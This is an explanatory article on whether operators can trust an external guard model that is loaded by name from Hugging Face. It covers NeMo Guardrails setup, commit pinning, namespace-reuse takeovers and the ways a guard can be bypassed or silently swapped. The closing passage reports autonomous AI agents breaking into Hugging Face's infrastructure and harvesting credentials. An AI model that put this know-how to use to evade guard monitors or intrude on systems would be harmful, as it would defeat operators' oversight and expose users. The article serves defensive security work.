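# Can a separately hosted guard model be trusted when the protected model is downloaded from a public hub?

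## What a guard model does and how it is joined to another model by name

A guard model is a language model that classifies a user's request, or another model's answer, as allowed or not allowed under a written policy. The model that converses with users is called the protected model. Companies that build chatbots use guard models as a second safeguard, in addition to the protected model's own training to refuse, and often run the guard on a separate server.

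Each of the two models consists of weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, and some smaller files that software needs to run them. Developers who release weights openly usually upload them to a hub, a public site such as Hugging Face where others can download them. Each model on the hub has a repository, which stores its files and a record of changes to them, and a repository identifier made up of an owner and a model name. For example, meta-llama/LlamaGuard-7b identifies the repository LlamaGuard-7b in Meta's account. An operator downloads the files to a suitable machine and starts a server program that accepts requests at an endpoint, which is a network address. The rest of the application then reaches the model through two short strings, an address and a name. Most of the problems with trusting this arrangement arise because neither string describes the files that produce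 the answers.

*PGuard* (2026) calls this sort of guard external because it runs as a separate model over the request and the answer. Native guards derive their signal from inside the protected model. An external guard needs only text, so an operator can put it in front of almost any model, but it must judge from the text alone. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) compared four public guards, including Llama Guard 3, and none had access to the protected model's activations, the intermediate values a model computes while producing an answer.

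Most guards in use in late 2026 are general language models retrained for classification. *TRACE* (2026) describes Meta's Llama Guard series, built on successive Llama models, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, trained on 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses. NVIDIA's current guard, *nemotron-3.5-content-safety*, also accepts images. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard lets developers supply the policy it applies. IBM has Granite Guardian, and Mistral AI presented a small classifier in *Introducing Shieldstral*. Help Net Security's *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) covers a newer family of guards for software agents and calls Llama Guard 3 the most widely downloaded content-safety model.

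### The path of one request

NeMo Guardrails is NVIDIA's library for placing checks, which NVIDIA calls rails, around a language model. Its documentation includes a detailed example with Llama Guard. The library sits between the application and the protected model. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, it checks every request before the model receives it and every answer before the user sees it.

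Suppose a user asks how burglars usually get into houses. The library copies the question into a prompt template and sends the result to the guard's endpoint. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the template for LlamaGuard-7b. It starts with the task, which is to check for unsafe content in the messages of one named role, either the user or the assistant. The policy comes next, followed by the conversation. The template ends with the required format for the verdict, which is "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if unsafe, the violated categories on the second.

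The policy has six categories, from violence and hate to self-harm, and each lists what an assistant should not do and what it can do. Under criminal planning, an assistant should not help with a theft, but it can explain how people commit crimes as long as the explanation is not detailed enough to serve as a roadmap. The burglary question is close to that limit. Meta also requires that the conversation contain no assistant answer when the guard is judging a user's message, so the guard has to classify the question without knowing how the protected model would answer it.

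The guard produces only those one or two lines of text, which have no effect unless ordinary code acts on them. A function that NVIDIA documents in *nemoguardrails.library.llama_guard.actions* parses the reply into a yes-or-no value and a list of violated policies. The library also runs short scripts, called flows, at given stages. In the flow in NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard Integration*, the bot refuses and processing stops if the value shows that the message is not allowed.

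If the question passes the input check, the application may add other text to it before the protected model receives it. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Sequence Diagrams* places several optional stages between the input check and the output check. An application with a knowledge base fetches relevant documents and inserts them into the prompt, and an application with tools may run them and add the results. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* assigns content safety to input and output only, and leaves documents and tool calls to other kinds of rail. The protected model therefore often receives a longer text than the guard classified, and the input check would not have covered a harmful instruction inside a fetched document.

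After the protected model answers, the library fills a second template, which asks about the assistant's role and puts the user's message above the answer, and sends it to the same guard. The context matters because the same sentence can be harmless after one question and dangerous after another. Versions of Llama Guard handle it somewhat differently. For Llama Guard 2, Meta narrowed the instruction to the last message of the role being checked. Llama Guard 3, according to Mozilla.ai's page *Llama Guard*, judges the answer together with its prompt against 14 hazard categories instead of six. An operator who moves from one version to another therefore changes the policy as well as the weights.

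Some text never reaches the guard, even on the output side. The protected model may write out its reasoning before it answers, and the sample in NVIDIA's *Configuration Structure*, which covers a hosted version of the library, leaves that reasoning out of the output check. Earlier turns of the conversation reach a check only if the operator's template includes them. Even then, if the prompt exceeds its maximum length (16,000 characters by default), the software removes the oldest turns until the rest fits. The guard may therefore receive only part of a request that a user spreads over a long conversation.

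Timing can weaken the output check too. Many chatbots stream their answers, showing them piece by piece as the model writes. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* lists a default piece size of 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), with 50 tokens carried over from the previous piece. By default, the user receives each piece before the check runs, so a block ends the stream only after the user has read the offending text. Operators can run the check first, but this delays the answer. Streaming is off by default, but the complete example in NVIDIA's *Configuration YAML Schema Reference* turns it on and keeps the default order.

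### What the sample configuration settles

The operator describes both models in one configuration file. In NVIDIA's *Model Configuration for NeMo Guardrails*, one sample entry names meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter chat model from Meta, as the main model. Another names meta-llama/LlamaGuard-7b as the guard, which is the first of the Llama Guard series, now at version 4. These minimal documentation samples show which facts the format has room for, but not what operators typically record. A careful operator may well record elsewhere what the samples leave out.

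| Field | Protected model | Guard | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| type | main | llama_guard | The role of the entry | Whether any check uses the entry |
| engine | openai | openai | The protocol for talking to the server | Who runs the server; OpenAI need not be involved |
| model | meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | meta-llama/LlamaGuard-7b | The name that goes out with each request | Which files the server has loaded |
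| base_url | Local machine, port 5000 | Local machine, port 5000 | Where requests go | Which program is listening there |
| api_key | EMPTY | EMPTY | A placeholder where the software expects a key | Who else may use the server |

In this arrangement, the library only passes the name in the model field to a server that is already running. This field is the easiest to misread because it looks like an instruction to fetch a repository from the hub. Whoever starts the server decides which files the name refers to. NVIDIA's *Self-hosting Llama Guard using vLLM* gives the command for starting the server with vLLM, a widely used server program for language models. The command includes a port number and the repository identifier but no revision (a particular version of the repository), so vLLM loads the repository's default version.

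A separate vLLM option sets the name under which the server answers. The default is the repository identifier, but an operator can choose a different name or several names, and the server will respond to any of them. Someone could therefore start vLLM on a modified copy of Llama 3.1, assign it the public name, and run NVIDIA's sample unchanged. There are innocent reasons to do this, such as keeping an application working while a team tests its own fine-tuned version. But the name in the configuration file only has to match a name set on the server, so it is not evidence of which model is running.

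The operator can't supply the missing information through the file. The schema reference lists seven attributes for a model: the type, the engine, the name, the mode (chat or plain text), the name of a variable holding the key, a cache setting, and a group of free parameters. None of them is for a revision or a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. The free parameters don't help either, because the library sends them with each request, after the server has loaded the weights. Any guarantee about the files therefore has to come from the server's side.

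The type field also leaves a gap, because adding a guard to the list of models does not switch it on. The operator must also list the input flow and the output flow by name, and both lists are empty by default. NVIDIA's library checks that every model a flow refers to by type has an entry in the file, which catches a flow without a guard. The check does not help an operator who has entered a guard but forgotten the flows, and the file will still look as if a guard were in use.

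The two sample entries appear separately on NVIDIA's page and use the same port. Served side by side, the two models would need different ports, and the Llama Guard integration does give the guard its own, 5123. The sample addresses point to the local machine, but NVIDIA tells operators who run the library on another server to use the guard server's public IP address instead. The placeholder key is then worth reconsidering, because vLLM accepts requests without a key unless the operator sets one. Even a real key would only identify the caller to the server and give the caller no information about the model.

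Loading by bare name also happens outside this library. The installation instructions in the model card for NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* specify an exact version of PyTorch, the software that runs the calculations, but identify the guard model only by its repository identifier, without a version.

### Four conditions for trust

Whether an operator can trust such a guard depends on four conditions, any of which can fail while the other three hold.

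A safety evaluation covers particular weights with particular settings, so a result for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct applies to a deployment only if the deployment uses those weights. The configuration file cannot establish this, for the reasons above. In the hosted version of the library, the connection to the main model is even looser, because NVIDIA lets an incoming request override the main model's name, and one of its samples gives the main model an address but no name.

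The guard, likewise, has to be the one that somebody assessed, with the same weights and the same policy text. In NVIDIA's integration, the operator writes the policy text in a prompt file outside the guard's repository. Published evaluations do not always help to confirm a match. *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of tools that supervise language models, lists several commercial models under names that include a release date, but it lists open guards such as Qwen/Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B under their repository identifiers. Some of those identifiers contain a version number, but a repository can change while its identifier stays the same.

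Every request must also reach the guard, and software must act on the verdict. The flows must be in place, and output must be checked before it is streamed. The hosted version has a passthrough setting under which no rails apply. If the protected model's own endpoint accepts requests from anywhere without a key, a user or program can bypass the guard by contacting the endpoint directly. If the guard crashes or times out, it gives no verdict, and the outcome depends on how the surrounding code handles that.

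The guard also has to be accurate for this protected model and its users. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* tested 14 open guards on 79,331 samples from four existing datasets. The best recall, meaning the share of harmful items that a guard flags, was 83.97 percent, from a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen Guard, so even the best guard missed about one harmful item in six. Error rates also vary with the test material. For *Llama Guard*, Mozilla.ai reports a false-positive rate, the share of harmless items that it flags, of 2.8 percent on a test set called XSTest and 12.6 percent on another called OR-Bench. Because one guard's error rate can differ more than fourfold between two test sets, a published score is weak evidence of how the guard will perform on the requests and answers of the operator's own application, where nobody has tested it.

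## How a repository name becomes files, and what pinning fixes

NVIDIA's command for starting the Llama Guard server doesn't specify a revision, so the files the server loads depend on what is on the hub when it requests them and on what the machine has saved from earlier downloads. An operator can remove most of this uncertainty by pinning, which means requesting one exact recorded version of the repository. Pinning usually takes a single option, but it covers only one repository, and a running model often uses more than one source.

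### From a name to a running model

The software first has to determine whether the name refers to the hub. vLLM and Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, both accept either a repository identifier or a local folder path in the same field. If the directory where the program starts contains a folder called meta-llama/LlamaGuard-7b, the program loads that folder instead of the hub's files.

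Otherwise it looks up the name on the hub. If the owner has renamed the repository or moved it to another account, the hub redirects the request to the new location. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says the redirect is meant to keep existing applications working. The redirect covers the website, the programming interfaces and the common software libraries, so the operator sees no sign that the repository has moved. If the owner has deleted the repository, the hub returns a "not found" error. According to Hugging Face's *Repository Settings*, outsiders get the same error for a repository that its owner has made private.

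The next step is to choose a revision. Hugging Face's *Auto Classes*, the reference page for the loading functions in Transformers, gives "main" as the default. An operator can replace it with another branch, a tag or a commit. vLLM's option accepts the same three and otherwise uses "the default version". The hub resolves the revision to one commit. The download library then collects metadata about each file, including the commit's hash, a label for the file's content called an ETag, and a download address, according to Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download*. For files larger than a few megabytes, that address can belong to a content delivery network.

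A language model's repository typically holds the weights, a configuration file that describes the network's shape, and the files of the tokenizer, which cuts text into the tokens the model reads. Developers split a large model's weights across several files and add an index of which file holds which part. The example in Hugging Face's *Loading models* has six weight files.

The software keeps its downloads in a cache, a folder on the server's own disk. Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* sets out the layout, which vLLM shares because it uses Hugging Face's download library. Each repository gets one folder, named after its identifier, with three main parts:

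- "blobs" contains the files themselves, each stored under a hash of its content.
- "snapshots" contains one subfolder for each commit that the machine has downloaded, made up of links to the blobs.
- "refs" contains a short text file for each branch or tag, with nothing in it except a commit hash.

When asked for main, the software reads a hash from the text file, finds the subfolder for that hash, and gets the weights from there. Whenever it downloads something by branch or tag name, it updates the text file with the latest hash.

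Finally, the program reads the configuration file, which lists the model type, and picks the matching code. If the type is missing, Transformers looks for known patterns in the repository's name. The program builds a network filled with random numbers, replaces them with the downloaded weights, and begins to accept requests. It then runs from memory, so a change on the hub cannot affect it until somebody restarts the server.

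### Why only a commit stays fixed

Hugging Face's *Create and manage a repository* describes the hub as a collection of git repositories. Git is the version-control system most programmers use for source code. A commit is one recorded state of all the files in a repository. Git computes the commit's hash from those files, the previous commit's hash, and details such as the author and date, so in practice two different states do not share a hash.

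A branch is a name that points to a commit. When the owner uploads a change to the main branch, git records a new commit and moves the name to it. A tag also points to a commit. Developers attach tags such as v1.0.0 to releases and by convention leave them in place, but a repository's owner can delete a tag and recreate it on a different commit. In *Silent Injection*, the security researchers Hinds and Kammel therefore count loading by tag as unsafe, just like loading by branch.

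Weights are too large for git to handle well, so the hub stores them through an extension called Git LFS and keeps only a small pointer in the repository. The pointer contains a SHA-256 hash of the weights file. If someone changes a single number in the weights, that hash changes, which changes the pointer and the commit hash. A commit therefore pins the exact contents of the weights file.

However, a new commit may leave the weights unchanged, because even correcting a typo in the description creates a commit. In Hugging Face's example of its cache, two commits have different description files but share one 321-megabyte weights file, which is stored on disk only once. If two servers are on different commits, an operator should compare the hashes of the individual files before concluding that the models differ.

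The hash also has to be complete. The cache software treats a string as a commit hash only if it has 40 hexadecimal characters, and looks up anything else as a branch or tag name. Unit 42's example of pinning uses a 16-character value, which would not count as a commit under this rule.

### One configuration, different files

Suppose a company runs two guard servers behind one address, and both use the same start command, which doesn't specify a revision. The days and commits in this table are illustrative.

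| Day | What happens | Server A runs | Server B runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Server A starts with an empty cache | Commit 1 | Not yet started |
| Wednesday | The owner uploads commit 2 to main | Commit 1 | Not yet started |
| Thursday | Server B starts with an empty cache | Commit 1 | Commit 2 |
| Friday | Server A restarts while the hub is unreachable | Commit 1 | Commit 2 |
| Saturday | Server A restarts with the hub reachable | Commit 2 | Commit 2 |

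From Thursday until Saturday, the guard that judges a message depends on which server handles the request, and the two guards may classify the same message differently. Neither the configuration files nor the replies show which guard is running. The files are identical, and vLLM fills the model field of each reply with the name under which it serves the model, which is the same on both servers. A cloud platform that adds servers automatically at busy times can cause the same mismatch without anyone deciding to update the guard.

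On Friday, a server that cannot reach the hub can still start on its old files if they are all in its cache. According to Hugging Face's *Downloading files*, the library raises an error for a missing network only if it cannot find the file in the cache. On Saturday, the server can reach the hub again and downloads the newer files. The library keeps the earlier file when it downloads an update, according to Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system*, so the company could return to commit 1 on server A, but only if someone noticed the change and knew which hash to request.

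A branch can move during a download. In the forum thread *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained*, two users traced how Transformers handles this. The library fetches the configuration file first, records its commit, and looks in the cache for other files from that commit. If a file is missing, the library requests it from the hub under the original revision, which may still be main. An upload between these requests could leave a server with the configuration from one commit and the weights from the next. Another function, snapshot_download, fetches a whole repository and avoids this problem by resolving the branch only once. This account comes from a reading of the source code in a forum, not from official documentation, and the mixture is probably rare because it requires an upload during the download. Pinning prevents it because every request names the same commit.

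### What a pinned commit guarantees

To pin a model in Transformers, the operator passes the full hash as the revision. In vLLM, the operator adds the hash to the start command after `--revision`. The owner's later uploads then don't affect the deployment, and every new or restarted server with that pin gets the same files from the repository. The pin should also survive a rename, since the redirect leads to the same repository with the same history.

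The more worrying case is a name that passes to a stranger, which can happen after its owner deletes the account. The stranger's repository has different commits with different hashes, so a server that requests the old hash won't load the stranger's files. If the server still has the old commit in its cache, it finds the saved folder by its hash and loads the original files. Otherwise, the hub has nothing under that hash, and the load fails with Hugging Face's RevisionNotFoundError. The new owner could upload a copy of the old history, which would make the old hash exist again, but it would still identify the old content.

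This conclusion follows from the library's documented rules, and a direct test would make it firmer. Unit 42 took over abandoned names on the hub and recommends pinning as a defence, but it does not report trying to load a pinned revision from any of those names.

Pinning fixes the content of the files but does not keep them available. The owner can still delete the repository or make it private, and a new server with an empty cache then cannot start. Hinds and Kammel describe pinned revisions as immune to upstream manipulation, but this is true only of the content. For a guard, a failed start is better than a silent switch to other weights, as long as the application blocks traffic when it gets no verdict. If the application lets traffic through instead (fails open), users reach the protected model with no guard. An operator can avoid depending on the hub by keeping a private copy of the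 files, which Unit 42 recommends for production systems.

Users still have to trust the hub even with the hash, because the library names each cached file after the ETag it received from the hub. Anyone who doubts that the hub sent the right content has to recompute the file's hash and compare.

Pinning also doesn't ensure that the files were good when the operator chose them. If a guard's weights already contained a hidden fault, every server pinned to that version will load it. Pinning keeps out later corrections too. If the developer repaired the guard's chat template (the file that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads), a pinned server would keep using the faulty template until the operator moved the pin.

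The choice of commit is therefore as important as the decision to pin. An evaluation like BELLS-O, which lists a guard only by its repository identifier, does not help the operator choose a commit. The operator can still test the pinned commit, and the pin ensures that the results continue to apply to the files on the server.

### What a pin on one repository leaves loose

The tokenizer is the easiest part to overlook. In Transformers, a program loads it in a separate call from the model, and the safe code examples in Hinds and Kammel give a commit hash in both calls. Hugging Face documents that the configuration and the image and video processors are also loaded separately, each with its own revision, which defaults to main. A developer who pins the weights but forgets the tokenizer gets the newest tokenizer, so the model could receive different tokens for the same sentence even though its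 weights are unchanged. The chat template usually comes with the tokenizer's files, so it would be unpinned too.

vLLM has one option for naming the tokenizer, which may come from another repository altogether, and a second for its revision. If the operator leaves the second unset, vLLM's documentation gives "the default version", which does not make clear whether the tokenizer follows the hash set for the weights. Setting both removes the doubt.

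Transformers and vLLM contain the code for common architectures, but some developers supply their own in a repository on the hub. That code runs on the server when the model loads, so both programs won't run it unless the operator turns on an option called trust_remote_code. Hugging Face advises anyone who does so to load the model from a specific commit, in case the code has changed. This is enough if the weights and the code share a repository. If the weights' configuration refers to code in a second repository, pinning the first keeps the reference unchanged, but not necessarily the code it points to. vLLM has a third option, --code-revision, to pin that code.

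A library can drop a correct pin before it takes effect. In a hub discussion titled *code_revision problem with ST*, a user wanted to pin the version of the code behind jina-embeddings-v3, a model that turns text into numerical vectors. The user was loading the model through Sentence Transformers, a library built on top of Transformers, and found that this library removed the setting before the model's own code could use it. The user later closed the issue because the need had passed. This is only one report about one model, but a setting in a configuration file does not prove that the last program in the chain received it.

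Adapters create a similar gap. An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained to modify a larger parent model, and many developers who fine-tune a model publish only the adapter. Its configuration names the parent by repository identifier. If a company adapts a guard to its own policy this way and pins only the adapter, the parent, which holds nearly all the weights, can still follow main. The company has to pin the parent's revision too. vLLM loads adapters through a separate option, --lora-modules, so the hash the operator gives for the main model does not cover them.

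Some settings may also come from outside the pinned repository. vLLM can load the model's configuration from another repository, and its list of options includes no separate revision for that repository. The generation settings, such as how randomly the model chooses words, normally come from the model's own repository, where the pin covers them. But the operator can point vLLM to a different folder or override individual values in the start command. These settings may include a length limit on every answer the server gives, and a very low limit could cut off the list of violated categories that follows Llama Guard's verdict.

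The last gap is the inference software, which runs the model's calculations. By default, vLLM uses its own implementation of a model if it has one, and otherwise the Transformers version. A new release of vLLM could therefore switch a model from one implementation to the other without any change to the files from the hub. If a commit contains the weights in two formats, vLLM loads safetensors, the newer and safer format, by default.

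The two programs can also run the same weights at different precision. vLLM's automatic setting converts 32-bit models to 16-bit, while Transformers uses the precision given in the configuration file or, if none is given, that of the stored weights. Such differences are usually small and would mostly affect messages on which the guard is almost undecided, but an operator who wants repeatable verdicts has to record the software version and settings along with the commit hash.

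### How many projects pin

Hinds and Kammel tried to measure how often developers leave models unpinned. They started from the top 50,000 open-source repositories on GitHub and found 1,668, spread over 1,100 organisations, that use Hugging Face's libraries. Their software searched the code for loading calls without running it (static analysis) and checked whether the calls gave a commit hash. They rated 1,618 repositories unsafe, 48 partly safe and 2 safe. The unsafe group makes up 97 percent, so their headline figure of 99 percent apparently includes the partly safe ones. They give no date for the scan.

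The result is good evidence that almost everyone accepts the default in public code, but much weaker evidence about companies' private production systems, which were not in the sample. Public repositories include tutorials and research code that nobody deploys. Loading a dataset without a hash counts as an unsafe pattern, so a repository's rating may have nothing to do with its models. The listed patterns are also all Python calls, so a scan for them would miss a company that sets the revision in vLLM's start command or loads a checked copy from its own storage. The audit cannot show whether private systems are more careful than public code or just as loose. It also did not check whether anyone had replaced a model.

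A second study, *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues, 2025), reports a much lower figure. The researchers scanned 200 open-source Python systems that use language models and found unpinned models in 72 of them, or 36 percent. They list missing version pins among five "code smells", coding habits that do not directly cause a failure but make software less reliable or harder to maintain. Missing pins produced 2,472 of the study's 6,337 alerts, more than any other smell, which the researchers attribute to developers repeating the same model name throughout a project.

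The figures of 97 and 36 percent are compatible because the two studies counted different things. Hinds and Kammel included only projects that use Hugging Face's libraries. Mahmoudi and colleagues also included users of commercial services, where pinning means using a dated name such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20 instead of gpt-4o. They checked 23 of their alerts about missing pins by hand and confirmed 22, but did not estimate how many cases their tool missed, so the true share in their sample may be higher than 36 percent.

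Developers can check their own code with Bandit, a free security scanner for Python. Hinds and Kammel contributed its rule *B615*, available since version 1.8.6, which flags downloads from the hub that have no revision or that use a branch or a tag. The rule rates the problem as medium severity and classifies it as CWE-494 (downloading code without an integrity check) in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. It can check that a hash is present, but not that anyone tested the commit it identifies. Bandit also reads only Python code, so it does not check a vLLM command in a separate start script, where an operator following NVIDIA's Llama Guard example would have to add the revision.

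## How the model behind a name can change

An operator who loads a guard by name, without specifying a commit, accepts whatever files the hub serves under that name at the time. The owner may upload a new version or hand the repository to someone else. A stranger may register a name that its owner gave up, or an intruder may get into the owner's account or the hub itself. An operator can also start with the wrong files by copying the name of a lookalike repository.

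| Route | What the operator would notice | Evidence that it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Update by the owner | Nothing in the configuration; a new commit on the repository's page | Routine |
| Transfer to a new owner | Nothing, as long as the hub redirects the old name | Routine; at least one guard has changed owners |
| Registration of a deleted name | An outage and then a recovery, or nothing if the model had moved before the deletion | Researchers demonstrated it on two cloud platforms |
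| Break-in at an account or the hub | At most a new commit that looks like an update | Intruders entered the hub in July 2026, but Hugging Face found no sign that they changed public models |
| Lookalike or re-uploaded copy | An unfamiliar owner in the repository identifier | Real cases, including a 2026 imitation of an OpenAI release |

None of the cases this table draws on is a documented replacement of a working guard with a harmful one. This is only mildly reassuring, because an operator who never recorded which commit a server runs would have no earlier version to compare against, and a careful replacement could go unnoticed and therefore unreported.

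### An update by the owner

One small guard has changed owners and been released in a new version. The company Laiyer.ai published a classifier that detects prompt injection, which is text written to make a language model follow someone else's instructions instead of the operator's. The classifier reads a prompt and returns 0 for harmless or 1 for an injection. In January 2024, Laiyer became part of the security company Protect AI, which released a second version later that year.

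LangChain, a widely used library for building applications on language models, then switched to the new version. The reason given in the message attached to the change, LangChain's *experimental[minor]: upgrade the prompt injection model*, was complaints from LangChain's users and others about false positives. The message's author writes that "we released" the new model, so the guard's new owner seems to have proposed the change.

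Protect AI published the new version in a separate repository with a name ending in "-v2". An application that loaded the model by its old name therefore kept the old classifier, including its false positives, until a developer changed the name. Developers who used LangChain's default model would have received a different guard when they upgraded the library. If their own code didn't name the guard, a review of that code would not show the change.

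The two versions score similarly. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* reports the developer's own test of both on 20,000 prompts from datasets not used in training. Recall rose from 99.6 to 99.74 percent, and precision, the share of flagged prompts that were injections, rose from 90.9 to 91.59 percent. These figures imply that false positives fell from about 1,000 to about 920 among roughly 9,900 harmless prompts, a modest gain for an update meant to address them.

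The training data changed more than the scores did. Protect AI trained the second version on a new dataset that contained only English prompts and targeted only injection. According to its card, the model does not detect jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety training) and produces false positives on system prompts, the standing instructions an operator gives a model. An operator who compared only the headline scores could miss a change in what the guard covers.

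Many owners upload each new version of a model to the main branch of its existing repository. An unpinned server can load the new version when it restarts, and the guard may then block a question it used to allow. The operator would probably look for the cause in the application first, since nobody on the team had changed the guard.

### A transfer to a new owner

Company purchases like Protect AI's are an ordinary reason for a model to change hands. Hugging Face lets owners make many transfers themselves. A user can move a repository to an organisation where they have write or admin rights. Someone with admin rights in one organisation and write or admin rights in another can move a repository between the two. For a transfer between two individual users, the owner has to write to Hugging Face.

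According to a reply in the forum thread *How to change your username*, the redirect from the old name keeps existing applications running, and the repository keeps its download count and likes. An operator who checks the page to see whether a model is still popular will find the familiar numbers. Only the owner's name, at the top of the page and in its address, visibly changes.

A transfer of ownership changes who can upload the next version, though it leaves the existing files unaltered. If a deployment isn't pinned to a version, a company the operator never assessed now decides which guard runs. An operator who chose the guard for its developer's reputation loses that reason without being told, though the new owner may well be more careful than the old one.

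Redirects have not always been so dependable. According to the same forum reply, whose writer does not work for Hugging Face, the company's staff helped an organisation move all its repositories in 2021 but warned that no redirect existed for that kind of move. In one 2022 case, an old identifier still worked in a browser and in git but failed in one of Transformers' loading functions. Developers merged a related fix that August. The writer found no current guarantee that old identifiers keep working after an organisation renames itself, though a failed download would at least alert the operator to the move.

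Old names also survive long after a purchase. Protect AI's card for the second version still links to a chat group under the name laiyerai and loads a picture from a GitHub account named laiyer-ai. Neither reference affects the classifier, but both show how easily a former owner's name stays in documents and code that nobody has a reason to edit. Any program that still requests a model from the hub under a former owner's name depends on who holds that name now.

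### A deleted name that a stranger registers

Saraf and Balassiano of Unit 42 examined what happens to a name after its owner leaves the hub (*Model Namespace Reuse*, September 2025). When a user or an organisation deleted its account, anyone could register the old account name and create a repository with the same model name as before. Any program that requested the old identifier without specifying a commit would then receive the new holder's files.

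The researchers illustrate this with an invented company, DentalAI, whose model, toothfAIry, finds cavities in dental images. Clinics and software developers build DentalAI/toothfAIry into their products. If DentalAI deletes its account, every new request for the model fails with a 404 ("not found") error. Someone has to deal with the failure and may discover that the owner has gone. But if a stranger registers the name before anyone investigates, the downloads start working again, and a busy operator could mistake the episode for a temporary fault at the hub.

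Now suppose another company, Dentalligence, buys DentalAI, moves the model to its own account and only then deletes the old account. Requests for DentalAI/toothfAIry get a 307 redirect to the model's new name, so nobody has to change any code. If a stranger later registers DentalAI and uploads a model named toothfAIry, the redirect stops and the hub serves the stranger's model. According to SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk*, this version is less likely to draw suspicion because there is no outage at any point.

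Before the stranger takes the owner's name, the risk is easy to check for, because in both situations the owner named in the configuration no longer has a page on the hub. Afterwards, the page exists again and the download succeeds, so checking for either doesn't reveal the risk.

#### The demonstrations on Google's and Microsoft's platforms

Saraf and Balassiano tested the takeover on two cloud platforms whose model catalogues draw on Hugging Face. One was Google's Vertex AI, a service for building and running machine-learning systems. Its catalogue, Model Garden, lets customers deploy a model from Hugging Face on Google's machines in a few steps. A green check mark beside a model means Google has verified that it can be deployed there.

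The researchers looked up the hub owner of each model in the catalogue. They found several models that Google still listed and marked as verified although the owners had deleted their accounts. They registered one of the deleted account names and uploaded a replacement model containing code that would connect back to their computers. When Vertex AI deployed the model under its old name, the researchers gained access to the container running it, a closed-off part of a machine with limited reach into the rest of Google's cloud. They removed the code from the repository after the demonstration.

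The check mark meant that Google had confirmed a model of that name would run on its platform. It stayed in place after the model's owner had gone, and a customer could easily have misread it as a judgement on the model's safety or on its owner.

The researchers repeated the exercise on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry and again found several models without owners. The replacement they uploaded gave them the permissions of the endpoint that ran it, and so initial access to the customer's Azure environment. They again removed the code afterwards.

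Saraf and Balassiano don't report that any of the models they took over was a guard. A screenshot of the replacement used on Vertex AI shows a text-classification model, and Protect AI lists its prompt-injection classifier under the same category. But the model's name is redacted, and the category includes many models unrelated to safety.

The replacements in the study's demonstrations were also conspicuous. They contained code that opens a connection to an outside computer, which a malware scanner or network monitor might catch. A replacement guard would not need such code, because ordinary weights that return "safe" too often would be enough. The study does not test this kind of replacement, so it does not show how long one would go undetected. It does show that a platform will fetch a stranger's model under a trusted name, which such a replacement would depend on.

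#### How far the problem reached

The researchers then searched GitHub for code that loads models from the hub and checked whether the owners of those models still existed. They found thousands of projects, several of them popular, that referred to names anyone could register. Some of these projects could no longer reach the model, but in others a redirect kept everything working, so the developers had no reason to suspect a problem. The names appeared in code, model cards, documentation, example notebooks and default settings. Names in default settings can be especially easy to miss because the person running the program never types them.

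The study reports "thousands" of references to names that someone could have taken, but gives neither an exact count nor the number of projects searched. Readers therefore cannot calculate a rate or compare the result with the share of projects that fail to pin their models. The study also does not count how many projects had received a stranger's model.

The problem can spread to other catalogues. Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data scientists, offers thousands of models that originated on Hugging Face. Saraf and Balassiano found that several of them had reusable names, but do not report a takeover on Kaggle. Someone who downloads a guard from a secondary catalogue may never visit Hugging Face and would have little reason to check whether the original owner still has an account there.

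#### What the companies changed

The researchers reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans its catalogue every day for models whose owners have disappeared from the hub and marks them "verification unsuccessful", which prevents customers from deploying them. This closes most of the gap on Vertex AI, but perhaps not all of it. If the scan looks only for missing owners, a stranger could avoid detection by registering a deleted owner's name before the next scan, because the account would exist again.

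Saraf and Balassiano also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face, but their article describes no measures by either company and concludes that the risk still exists. SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* also reports no response from either. Microsoft has since opened a newer collection, which Hugging Face (2026) presents as a curated catalogue, refreshed weekly, whose weights Microsoft stores in Azure in advance. Because the weights are already stored, the platform does not have to look up the name on the hub when a model is deployed. The protection then depends on what Microsoft checks when it refreshes the catalogue. The announcement came ten months after the study and does not present the collection as a response to Unit 42.

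It is unclear whether Hugging Face still releases the names of deleted accounts. The forum reply on usernames lists several possible reasons why the hub might reject a new name, including a guess that Hugging Face reserves the names of deleted accounts. An undated reply in another thread, *Claiming inactive username*, apparently from Hugging Face's staff, states that the company neither removes inactive accounts nor transfers their names. Under that policy, a developer who stops updating a guard but keeps the account does not expose its users to this kind of takeover. Users become exposed when someone deletes the account, perhaps while tidying up after a purchase.

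An operator should therefore assume that someone else can take over a deleted name. Pinning a commit keeps the new holder's files out, for the reasons given in the previous section.

### A break-in at the owner's account or at the hub

An intruder who gets into the owner's account can change a model whose name is still in use. People and programs upload to the hub with access tokens, long strings that serve as passwords, and anyone who holds a token with write permission for a repository can add a commit to it. The operator would see the right owner, the right name and a commit that looks like any other update. This is probably the hardest change to recognise in an unpinned deployment, because the usual check of the owner's name would find nothing wrong.

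TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform* reports that, after an earlier case of unauthorised access, Hugging Face abolished organisation-wide tokens, which made it easier to trace an action to a person. The company also improved its detection of leaked tokens and planned to retire an older kind that gives broad read or write access. These measures make a stolen token less useful, but owners can still lose working tokens.

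#### The intrusion of July 2026

An intruder inside the hub could in principle reach many owners' repositories at once. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) reports that an autonomous system of AI agents broke into part of the company's production infrastructure. The agents got in through a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's processing software run their code. They then collected credentials and moved through several internal server clusters over a weekend.

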